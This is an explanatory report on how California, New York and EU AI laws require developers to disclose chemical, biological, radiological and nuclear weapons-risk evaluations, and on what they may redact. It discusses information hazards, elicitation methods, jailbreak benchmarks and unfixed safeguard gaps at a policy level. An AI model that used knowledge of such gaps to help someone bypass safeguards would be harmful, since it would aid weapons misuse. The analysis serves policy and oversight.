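# Disclosing AI weapons risk: what transparency laws publish, redact and send to regulators in confidence

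## Which laws make AI developers disclose weapons risk?

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that make developers of the most capable AI models disclose how they assess the risk of very large harms, including a model helping someone to build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The rules mainly require a developer to write down how it tests for danger and what it does about the results, publish part of that information, and send part of it to officials. None of the three requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

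### Frontier models and weapons evaluations

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can handle many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The two state laws apply to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. Computing power is a rough measure of capability, but developers can estimate it before training begins. Because the measure may become less accurate over time, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definition still identifies the most advanced models.

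A weapons evaluation tests how much a model could help someone make or use a CBRN weapon. In the cheapest kind, the model answers written questions on the relevant science, and testers compare its answers with those of specialists. In red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get useful help out of the model. Controlled trials cost the most. One group of people attempts a harmless stand-in for part of the work with the model, and another group attempts it with internet search alone. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using it.

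Developers often run these tests on a version of the model without safeguards such as refusal training or an output filter, to learn what it could do for someone who bypassed them. They then test the safeguards separately. A low score is fairly good evidence of low risk if the testers tried hard, but a high score is harder to interpret because answering questions about a weapon is very different from building one.

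Legislators gave only brief reasons for including weapons. In the findings that open the California act, they express concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They cite testimony at legislative hearings and an expert report on frontier AI commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 had vetoed an earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, and told a working group to study the matter. The group's 2025 report became the basis of the present law, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. New York's findings repeat California's sentence about catastrophic risks almost word for word but leave out the examples. A recital in the EU's AI Act is more specific,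 listing among the risks of the largest models that they could lower the barriers to developing or acquiring weapons.

California's legislators also had a more practical motive. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but legislators found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so SB 53 made the practice mandatory.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

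Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

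Neither law defines "expert-level assistance", but both exclude any risk from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion builds a baseline into the definition, as an uplift trial does, so a model that merely repeats a textbook adds no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that gathers scattered public facts, corrects a user's mistakes and answers follow-up questions. Each fact is available elsewhere, but the tutoring probably isn't, and tutoring is close to the ordinary meaning of "assistance". Developers will decide such cases first, because both laws let them set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous.

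The definition of catastrophic risk also sets a minimum level of harm. A developer that foresaw a chemical attack injuring 40 people, with modest property damage, would have no catastrophic risk to report. Biological weapons meet the definition more easily because a contagious agent can spread far beyond the people it first infects.

### California

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, but most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

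A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including the developer's capability thresholds, the measures it takes when a model may cross one, its use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights (the numerical parameters someone would need to steal to run the model independently). The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

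Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers often include this in a system card, a longer document on the model's abilities and risks. A smaller developer has to publish only basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company with little revenue could therefore release a frontier model without publishing anything about weapons risk.

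The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and certain risk summaries in confidence, but only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it wrote for itself, but doesn't prescribe any particular weapons evaluation. A developer that promises a specific test and skips it violates the act and is liable, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones. A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection against the worst of these vague promises, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

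### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating future changes with lawmakers. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law by adopting the same computing and revenue thresholds (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The two laws' requirements for the framework and the transparency report are also essentially the same, but one difference in wording could matter. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it.

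New York's law differs from California's more in how it is administered. New York is setting up a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement identifying itself and its main owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law does not give private citizens a right to sue.

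New York's office can also write rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements if it judges that they would serve safety and transparency, so the state could expand what developers disclose about weapons risk without passing a new law. California's act gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparably broad power.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

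The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's obligations. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's counterpart to the frontier AI framework. It also sends a detailed Model Report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A developer can decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate this in some other way.

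The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be about $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

### Whether the state laws still stand

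Illinois followed California and New York by enacting its own frontier law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It draws heavily on their acts and is the first to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Some of its duties begin on 1 January 2027, but those concerning frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a wider consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

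The federal government has tried to stop state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to replace what he regards as a patchwork of state rules with one light national standard. The following month the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But an executive order can't void a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and as of 26 October 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules, according to Addicting Info's unsigned explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*

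Congress may yet pass a federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026, which would have preempted state laws for three years. They reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which has a narrower preemption clause. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the Act would create a similar scheme at the federal level, in which the largest developers would publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. If Congress does pass a preemptive statute, SB 53 has a clause that makes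 it yield to the extent that the two conflict.

The nearest threats in court come from lawsuits over other statutes. The Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems, on equal protection grounds that have little bearing on published safety frameworks. In a second, more relevant case, the company, now called SpaceXAI, argues that AB 2013, a California law requiring summaries of training data, violates the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears among legal experts that an appeals court ruling could undermine AI disclosure laws generally. The worry is reasonable, because SB 53 also compels companies to publish statements about their products. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports AB 2013, expected an opinion before the end of 2026, according to its *Training Data Transparency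 (AB 2013)* (2026).

### The difficulty with disclosure

All of these rules depend on outsiders being able to learn something from what developers disclose. To judge whether a developer took weapons risk seriously, readers need to know which tests it ran, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous capabilities, what the model got right, and whether the safeguards worked. Without that evidence, they can't check a developer's claim that the risk is acceptable.

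Some of the evidence about weapons risk could help an attacker. California's legislators exempted several kinds of report to the state from public records requests because they judged that disclosing the contents "could threaten public safety". The published documents pose the same problem, so both state laws let developers redact them. The EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office, not the public. Readers of a redacted document may struggle to tell whether the developer removed details because they were dangerous or because its tests were weak.

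## How could publishing a risk assessment help someone build a weapon?

A published risk assessment could help an attacker in three ways. They might learn something technical from it, identify a promising route to a weapon or a useful model, or find out where a model's safeguards are weak. The last two are possible even if the document contains no weapons science, so removing the obviously dangerous passages isn't always enough.

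### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his types apply to weapons evaluations. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without the details. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it, so a developer that reported a model's success at a new step would create an idea hazard even if it withheld the model's answer.

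An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has far too many options to investigate, and a document that singles out the most dangerous ones narrows the search. Weapons evaluations are unusually likely to create this hazard because good testers choose the tasks that would matter most to an attacker.

A signaling hazard arises when an action reveals something about the person or organization behind it. Bostrom's examples concern reputation. Able researchers, for instance, may avoid a topic that attracts cranks because working on it would make them look unserious. Similarly, a developer that frankly reports alarming results may look more reckless than a competitor that tested less. Withholding information can also send a signal. If a company publishes a sample chemistry question with every model and then stops, readers may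 guess that the newest model did well. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because an adversary may infer that it is valuable.

Biologists have had to make these decisions about real papers. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends weighing how much a disclosure would help good and bad actors, then disclosing in whatever way puts the bad ones at the greatest disadvantage, rather than simply choosing between openness and secrecy. The best approach depends on who the bad actors are. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an easy result themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to work out even an easy result alone. Much of the worry about AI and weapons concerns novices, so "any expert could work this out" is a weaker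 argument for publishing than it sounds.

Their cases include the H5N1 influenza papers, but a less famous one shows more clearly how withholding information can do harm. In 2013 researchers who believed they had found a new form of a dangerous toxin published their findings without its genetic sequence, because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. This also limited how many groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claim about antitoxins, a mistake that the secrecy had made harder to find.

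### From the headline to the gaps in safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which drew on discussions among the leading AI developers that belong to the Forum, sorts evaluation details into three tiers by sensitivity. One is for the public, one for trusted networks of researchers and officials, and one for the few parties directly responsible for a model's safety. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in some of this secrecy, and the brief mentions proprietary concerns alongside misuse, but it gives reasons that outsiders can judge.

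The headline finding, for example that a model gives novices no significant help, is usually the least sensitive part of a risk assessment. An attacker learns little from it except whether the model is worth trying, and without it readers don't know what the developer concluded. A headline finding is more dangerous if it identifies a model as both capable and poorly protected, so the Forum makes some of its public categories depend on the results. If tests on an unreleased model revealed something that could significantly increase biological risk, the Forum would leave out the model's name.

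Describing the type of task reveals slightly more. From a phrase like "diagnosing failed laboratory procedures", an attacker could infer that experts regard troubleshooting as an obstacle, although anyone who has worked in a laboratory already knows that. Readers need the description to interpret a score, because recalling a fact is much easier than planning an experiment. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's risk framework, gives about this much detail on its private tests. It describes them as covering workflows that correspond directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

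Scores, grading rules and human baselines help honest readers far more than attackers. Without a human baseline, readers can't tell whether a model that answers 60% of questions correctly is better than a specialist or worse than a student. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that the word "expert" means little without the person's qualifications. An attacker who sees the same numbers learns roughly how far to trust the model's advice. That could help someone who can't judge the answers themselves, but the gain is small, and the Forum recommends publishing human baselines.

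A threat model is an account of who might attack, what they would attempt and where AI would help them. An outline of one is fairly harmless, and readers need it to tell whether the developer tested for the right danger. A test designed around novices, for instance, may show little about what a trained scientist could do with the AI. A detailed threat model is more dangerous because it breaks an attack into steps and identifies the hardest ones, so an attacker could use it as a plan. The Forum would share detailed threat models only within trusted networks, and would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private.

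Outside reviewers want developers to publish more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, praises one company for publishing an outline of its biological and chemical risk model but marks it down because the outline could describe more concretely how harm could occur. The grading criteria allow developers to redact dangerous information, but a developer that wants a better grade still has to publish something closer to the kind of document that the Forum would keep from the public.

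Publishing a test's questions could help someone build a weapon, because a complete set shows which problems experts consider relevant, and a precisely worded question sometimes contains a good part of its answer. But readers who see no questions can't judge whether the test was difficult or had much to do with weapons. One redacted example gives them some basis for judging, and both the Forum and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish one. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say whether the example is typical of the test.

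The model's outputs are more sensitive than the questions because some may be correct answers. Publishing them with grades is more dangerous still, because a novice who can't tell whether a plausible answer is correct could rely on a specialist's high mark. But readers who can't see the outputs have to trust the graders' judgment of how useful they were.

Developers also use methods to draw out a model's full ability, such as giving it software tools, training it further or improving its instructions. An attacker who copied these methods would have a more capable assistant for every question, including ones the testers never asked. But when developers leave them out, honest readers can't tell how far to trust a low score. The Forum reports that many experts want the methods made public, but it found too little agreement and put them in its trusted tier. It suggests that developers publish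 the number of hours they spent, or general principles. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

Known gaps in safeguards are the most sensitive detail. Someone who learns of one can exploit it without understanding any science until the developer fixes it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators with deep access to a model could learn of weaknesses in its filters that would help adversaries if leaked. They still favor giving evaluators more access under tight controls, because outsiders who know how the safeguards work can find blind spots that the developer missed. If the public learns nothing about the gaps, it can't tell whether a safeguard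 is strong or untested.

For these gaps, the Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. Waiting for a fix doesn't help with an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing harmless tasks instead of dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that studying AI assistance with weapons development, or publishing the results, could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The risk is greatest for uplift studies that involve real tasks. These legal limits, together with information hazards, push researchers towards "benign proxy tasks", which are similar but harmless procedures such as making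 a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience complete harmless biology tasks. They gave 153 participants five tasks over eight weeks, randomly assigning about half to use AI models as well as the internet and the rest to use the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

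So few people finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect, and AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But because the tasks were harmless, Hong and colleagues could publish their success criteria and margins of error in detail. They still asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publication and authorize it. The board included one representative from each of two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum.

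Written tests involve a similar compromise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a public chemistry benchmark whose questions cover knowledge related to misuse but leave out anything too sensitive to release. The models it compares scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

It is difficult to infer weapons risk from a harmless proxy task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers measure how closely a proxy resembles the task of concern in several respects, and publish those measurements so that others can build on them. This would make the results easier to interpret. But the more convincingly researchers explain why a harmless procedure resembles a dangerous one, the more they reveal about the dangerous one. Using a proxy therefore moves some of the hazard from the experiment to the explanation of its results. The Forum would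 restrict detailed interpretation of proxy results to trusted networks.

### Combining details

A developer that checks each detail separately may still publish something dangerous. Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous information to puzzle pieces. Each piece is less dangerous when many others remain unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. A detail that is harmless today could therefore become hazardous when someone else publishes another piece. Suppose one company's report identifies the stage where novices usually fail, and a competitor reports that its own model is especially good at that kind of work. Each company might see no problem in its own report, but an attacker who read both would know what to ask and which model to use.

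Attackers can combine models as well as documents. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, warns that malicious users could exploit differences between models by querying several of them. A public comparison of refusal rates for each type of request would make this easier by showing which model refuses least often.

Readers can also undo a redaction with simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer tests a model on five subjects with the same number of questions in each, publishes an overall score of 60%, and withholds the score for the most sensitive subject. If the four published scores are 50%, 55%, 55% and 60%, they can work out that the missing one is 80%.

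Nobody can take these details back after publication, because readers may already have copied them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, therefore treats every disclosure decision as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. It publishes results for each kind of hazard only as totals across all the systems tested, so readers can't look up which system is weakest against a particular hazard.

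A developer that is unsure whether to publish a detail has a good reason to wait, because publication can't be undone. This is a weaker argument for withholding the detail forever, since some information becomes less sensitive, such as a safeguard gap that the developer has fixed. Other information can become more hazardous over time, as Lewis and colleagues note, especially if it depends on a technique that is about to become much cheaper.

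### An invented evaluation

Suppose a developer tests a model called Heron for its ability to help with biological weapons. The developer could report the same evaluation at three levels of detail. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| Part of the evaluation | Short summary | Intermediate version | Full record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | "Biology knowledge" | 120 short-answer questions about why laboratory procedures fail | Every question, with Heron's graded answers |
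| Scores | "Acceptable risk" | Heron without safeguards 65%, specialists 60%, novices with internet search 30% | Each group's score on each question |
| Drawing out ability | "Extensive testing" | 300 hours of work, which raised Heron's score from 45% to 65% | The tools, extra training and instructions |
| Safeguards | "Robust" | Blocked 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests | The 30 requests that got through |

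The short summary gives an attacker almost nothing, but readers can't tell from it whether the evaluation was careful or hasty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a developer publishes nothing about an outside review. This protects sensitive material, but outsiders can't judge whether the developer dealt with the problems the reviewers found.

Readers of the intermediate version learn that Heron without its safeguards did about as well as the specialists. The claim of acceptable risk must therefore depend heavily on the safeguards, and readers can ask how serious the 30 failures were. They can also use the number of questions, 120, to calculate that Heron's score has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points in either direction, so its five-point lead may be luck. An attacker learns that Heron is good at troubleshooting, that preparation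 improves it, and that some dangerous requests succeed, but not which requests those are or how to prepare the model.

The full record would give the attacker all of that. It would also let honest readers discover a flaw in the test. Suppose 40 of the 120 questions concern general laboratory skills that have little to do with weapons, and Heron's lead over the specialists came entirely from those questions. Heron answered 36 of them correctly, and the specialists averaged 26. On the 80 relevant questions, Heron got 42 right (52.5%) and the specialists averaged 46 (57.5%).

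The developer could publish those subtotals without revealing any questions. Readers would then know about the flaw, and an attacker would gain very little. SecureBio, an organization that evaluates models, has adopted a similar general policy in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It discloses enough for readers to interpret the results, and redacts, anonymizes or withholds hazardous material. But subtotals aren't enough if the developer describes the 30 successful requests as harmless near misses. Readers then need either the requests themselves or the word of someone who has seen them.

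### How much harm does publication add?

Skeptics object that much of the dangerous information is already public. *BioTIER* acknowledges that the biology literature contains high-risk knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues note that information relevant to weapons is available on the internet, although AI helps novices find and apply it faster. If a report contains only what an attacker could find in an hour, redacting it deprives readers of evidence and delays the attacker by only that hour. Lewis and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider information high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available information already provides.

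Developers make a similar argument about the models themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is immaterial compared with that of existing open-weight models. If so, drawing attention to Beam in a report shouldn't help an attacker much either, because equally useful models are already available. But if each new model adds only a little to the ones before it, every developer can call its own contribution immaterial while the total danger grows.

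Skeptics can also point out that the case for secrecy depends mostly on arguments and anecdotes. Bostrom expressly leaves aside how common or serious information hazards are. Lewis and colleagues offer some history, including the claim that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons program. This suggests that attention hazards are real, but it doesn't measure them, and it concerns a whole field of weapons, not the details of a test. Researchers could measure the effect of such details more directly by giving one group a redacted report and another the full version, then comparing their performance on a harmless proxy task. The experiment could only cover details that were safe to show participants.

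The harm could be large even though it hasn't been measured. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. But Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be skeptical when insiders ask for secrecy. That warning applies to AI developers, who are insiders with products to sell.

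Scores, human baselines and the amount of effort behind a test help readers a lot and attackers very little, so the skeptics' case is strongest for these. It is weakest for an unfixed gap in a released model's safeguards, which an attacker is unlikely to find in a textbook and could use the same day.

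## What may developers redact in California and New York?

California and New York let developers decide what to withhold. A developer may redact its published documents on any of five grounds, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. These duties apply only to redactions, so a developer that publishes a short summary can leave out the same details without explaining why.

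### The five grounds

California's redaction rule is section 22757.12(f) of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers documents that a developer publishes "to comply with this section", which are the frontier AI framework, the transparency report, and the justification for any material change to the framework. It doesn't cover extra disclosures, which the act encourages but doesn't require, so a developer can drop an optional table of test scores from its next system card without giving a reason.

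The clause provides that developers "may" redact, so it doesn't require them to. A developer wouldn't violate SB 53 by publishing something dangerous, although it might violate other laws.

A redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

SB 53 doesn't define a trade secret. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers passed that year and later replaced, defined it as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A private set of weapons questions could well qualify, even if the questions are harmless, because it costs money to write and loses value once competitors can train their models on it. A bad test result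 is a weaker candidate because competitors could make little use of it, though its release might hurt sales.

Letting developers redact trade secrets may also help SB 53 survive in court. In its lawsuit over AB 2013, the training-data law, xAI makes a First Amendment claim and also argues that the state is forcing it to disclose trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to a commentary by Sokhansanj. A developer would find it harder to make the Fifth Amendment argument against SB 53.

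The cybersecurity ground also protects only the developer's own interest. It clearly covers details of how a company guards its model weights. It applies less well to details of how someone with an ordinary account could talk a model into giving dangerous answers, because that doesn't involve breaking into anything. The developer would probably have to justify redacting those details on public safety grounds.

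Public safety is the broadest ground for redaction and the natural one for most weapons information. The clause doesn't require the danger to be severe or likely, or to involve the developer's own model. The national security ground protects only the United States, and the legal ground covers only federal and state law, so a developer that had promised a foreign government to keep a joint test secret would need another ground for the redaction. Developers may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing.

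The act doesn't define "necessary" either. In the ordinary sense of the word, cutting a whole paragraph isn't necessary if rounding a score or replacing one technical term would remove the danger. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's declared intent was "to create more transparency", which supports reading the exceptions narrowly.

Some evidence supports a looser reading. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, described it as requiring developers to publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He seems to have expected redaction to be routine. One legislator's description shouldn't outweigh the text, but the text lets developers make the initial decision about what to redact without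 an official's approval.

### Explaining a redaction and keeping the original

A developer that redacts something must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document. "Character" presumably means the kind of material removed. A note such as "We removed two sample questions about failed laboratory procedures because their wording gives away part of the answer" would be much more useful than "Redacted for public safety."

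The developer has to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It can therefore give a vague explanation only if a more informative one would cause some of the harm that the redaction is meant to prevent. A company can nearly always say that it removed a trade secret without revealing the secret. An open gap in a model's safeguards is harder to explain safely, because even a vague note might tell attackers that the gap exists. In an extreme case, the clause could allow a developer to give no explanation, and readers might not know that anything was missing.

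Legislators kept this duty despite objections from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The groups argued that making developers justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information.

The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't specify when the five years begin, but the date of publication is the obvious choice. On that reading, a company that published a redacted framework in January 2026 could discard the redacted passages in January 2031, even if people were still using models it had assessed under that framework. New York's 2025 text would have required developers to keep the full version for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

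SB 53 doesn't require a developer to show the retained text to anyone. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. Under SB 53 the Attorney General would have to obtain them through an investigation or a lawsuit.

### Summaries need no redactions

Weapons results appear in the transparency report, where a large developer has to include only "summaries" of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Redacting means removing something from a document, but a summary is a separate document that never contained the missing details. On the plain wording, a developer that summarizes has therefore redacted nothing, so the clause doesn't require it to explain what it left out or keep those details.

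Suppose two developers run the same weapons evaluation and each has a 40-page internal report. The first publishes its report with 12 pages blacked out, so it must explain the redactions and keep those pages for five years. The second publishes a two-page summary, which discloses far less but triggers neither duty. Critics can also question the first developer's decision to redact each of the 12 pages.

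The bill's history fits this reading. The same three business groups thanked legislators for amendments that changed the level of detail in the framework and dealt with "summaries for transparency reports". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

However, the committee also presented the bill as a way to prevent concealment like that of the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting". A court that took these aims seriously could require a summary to convey the substance of the results. "We found the risk acceptable" would then fail, because it reports the developer's decision, not its results. "The model answered 65% of the questions correctly" would probably pass. But that sentence omits the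 specialists' score and the hours the testers spent drawing out the model's ability, and it is hard to read the word "summaries" as requiring developers to publish either.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which implies that the public version is the one its staff follow rather than a summary. If the company removes a passage before publishing the framework, that is a redaction and the company must explain it. The company presumably still has to comply with the removed passage, although outsiders would have no way to notice a breach.

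A developer can avoid this too by writing a short framework and putting its detailed testing procedures in internal manuals, which it can change without telling the public. Doing so also reduces its legal risk, because departing from a manual doesn't in itself violate the act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation.

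### When leaving something out becomes misleading

The main limit on how little a developer can disclose in a summary is the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they followed their frameworks.

A developer that never mentions a particular test probably hasn't violated the ban, because silence isn't a statement. But a true statement can mislead by omission. Suppose a developer runs five weapons tests and its model outperforms specialists on two. A summary that reports only the other three and concludes that the model performs below specialist level is misleading. If the summary gives the three scores without a conclusion, the developer has a better defense, although many readers would assume there were only three tests. The act separately requires summaries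 of the assessments and their results, so the Attorney General could also argue that a report is incomplete if it omits two of the tests.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Even if a developer sincerely believed that publishing the two high scores would be dangerous, it wouldn't be reasonable to describe the model as below specialist level, because the developer could have disclosed that it was withholding two results. Legislators added this exception in the last round of amendments. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030 and could have checked a summary against the full record.

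New York's 2025 text would have explicitly prohibited developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in their documents. A careless developer could have argued that it didn't know its statement was misleading. The current rule is stricter in this respect, because an honest but unreasonable mistake can still be a violation. But lawmakers dropped the word "omissions" when they replaced the text, and a developer accused of leaving something out would surely point to that.

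The ban on false statements also covers explanations of redactions. A developer that cites public safety to hide an embarrassing result has made a false statement about how it manages risk, and the Attorney General could prove it by comparing the explanation with the unredacted text the developer retained. The developer would not be making such a statement if it just left the result out of a summary.

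### New York's two versions

The bill that amended the RAISE Act, introduced by the New York State Assembly (2026), adopts California's rules almost word for word. Section 1421(5) has the same five grounds for redaction, qualified duty to explain and five-year retention period. The transparency report also needs only summaries, and the ban on misleading statements has the same exception.

New York's redaction clause could have more effect on frameworks than California's, because New York requires developers to describe each topic "in detail". In California, a developer might satisfy the act by explaining in general terms how it chooses a capability threshold. In New York, a developer that left the threshold itself out of the framework would have trouble calling the description detailed. It would have to publish the threshold, or redact it and explain why.

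The words "in detail" don't apply to the transparency report, so New Yorkers may learn more about a developer's plans for testing a model than about what the tests found. The state's new AI office could change this by rule, for example by requiring each summary to list the tests whose results it leaves out.

The 2025 text instead defined "appropriate redactions" as those a developer needed to make for public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, or compliance with state or federal law. The public safety ground applied only "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks". Under that wording, a company that withheld a detail would have needed to identify a plausible way for it to cause harm, and couldn't have relied on the possibility that someone might someday combine it with another publication. The current clause has no such phrase, so a critic would have to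 argue for the same requirement from the word "necessary".

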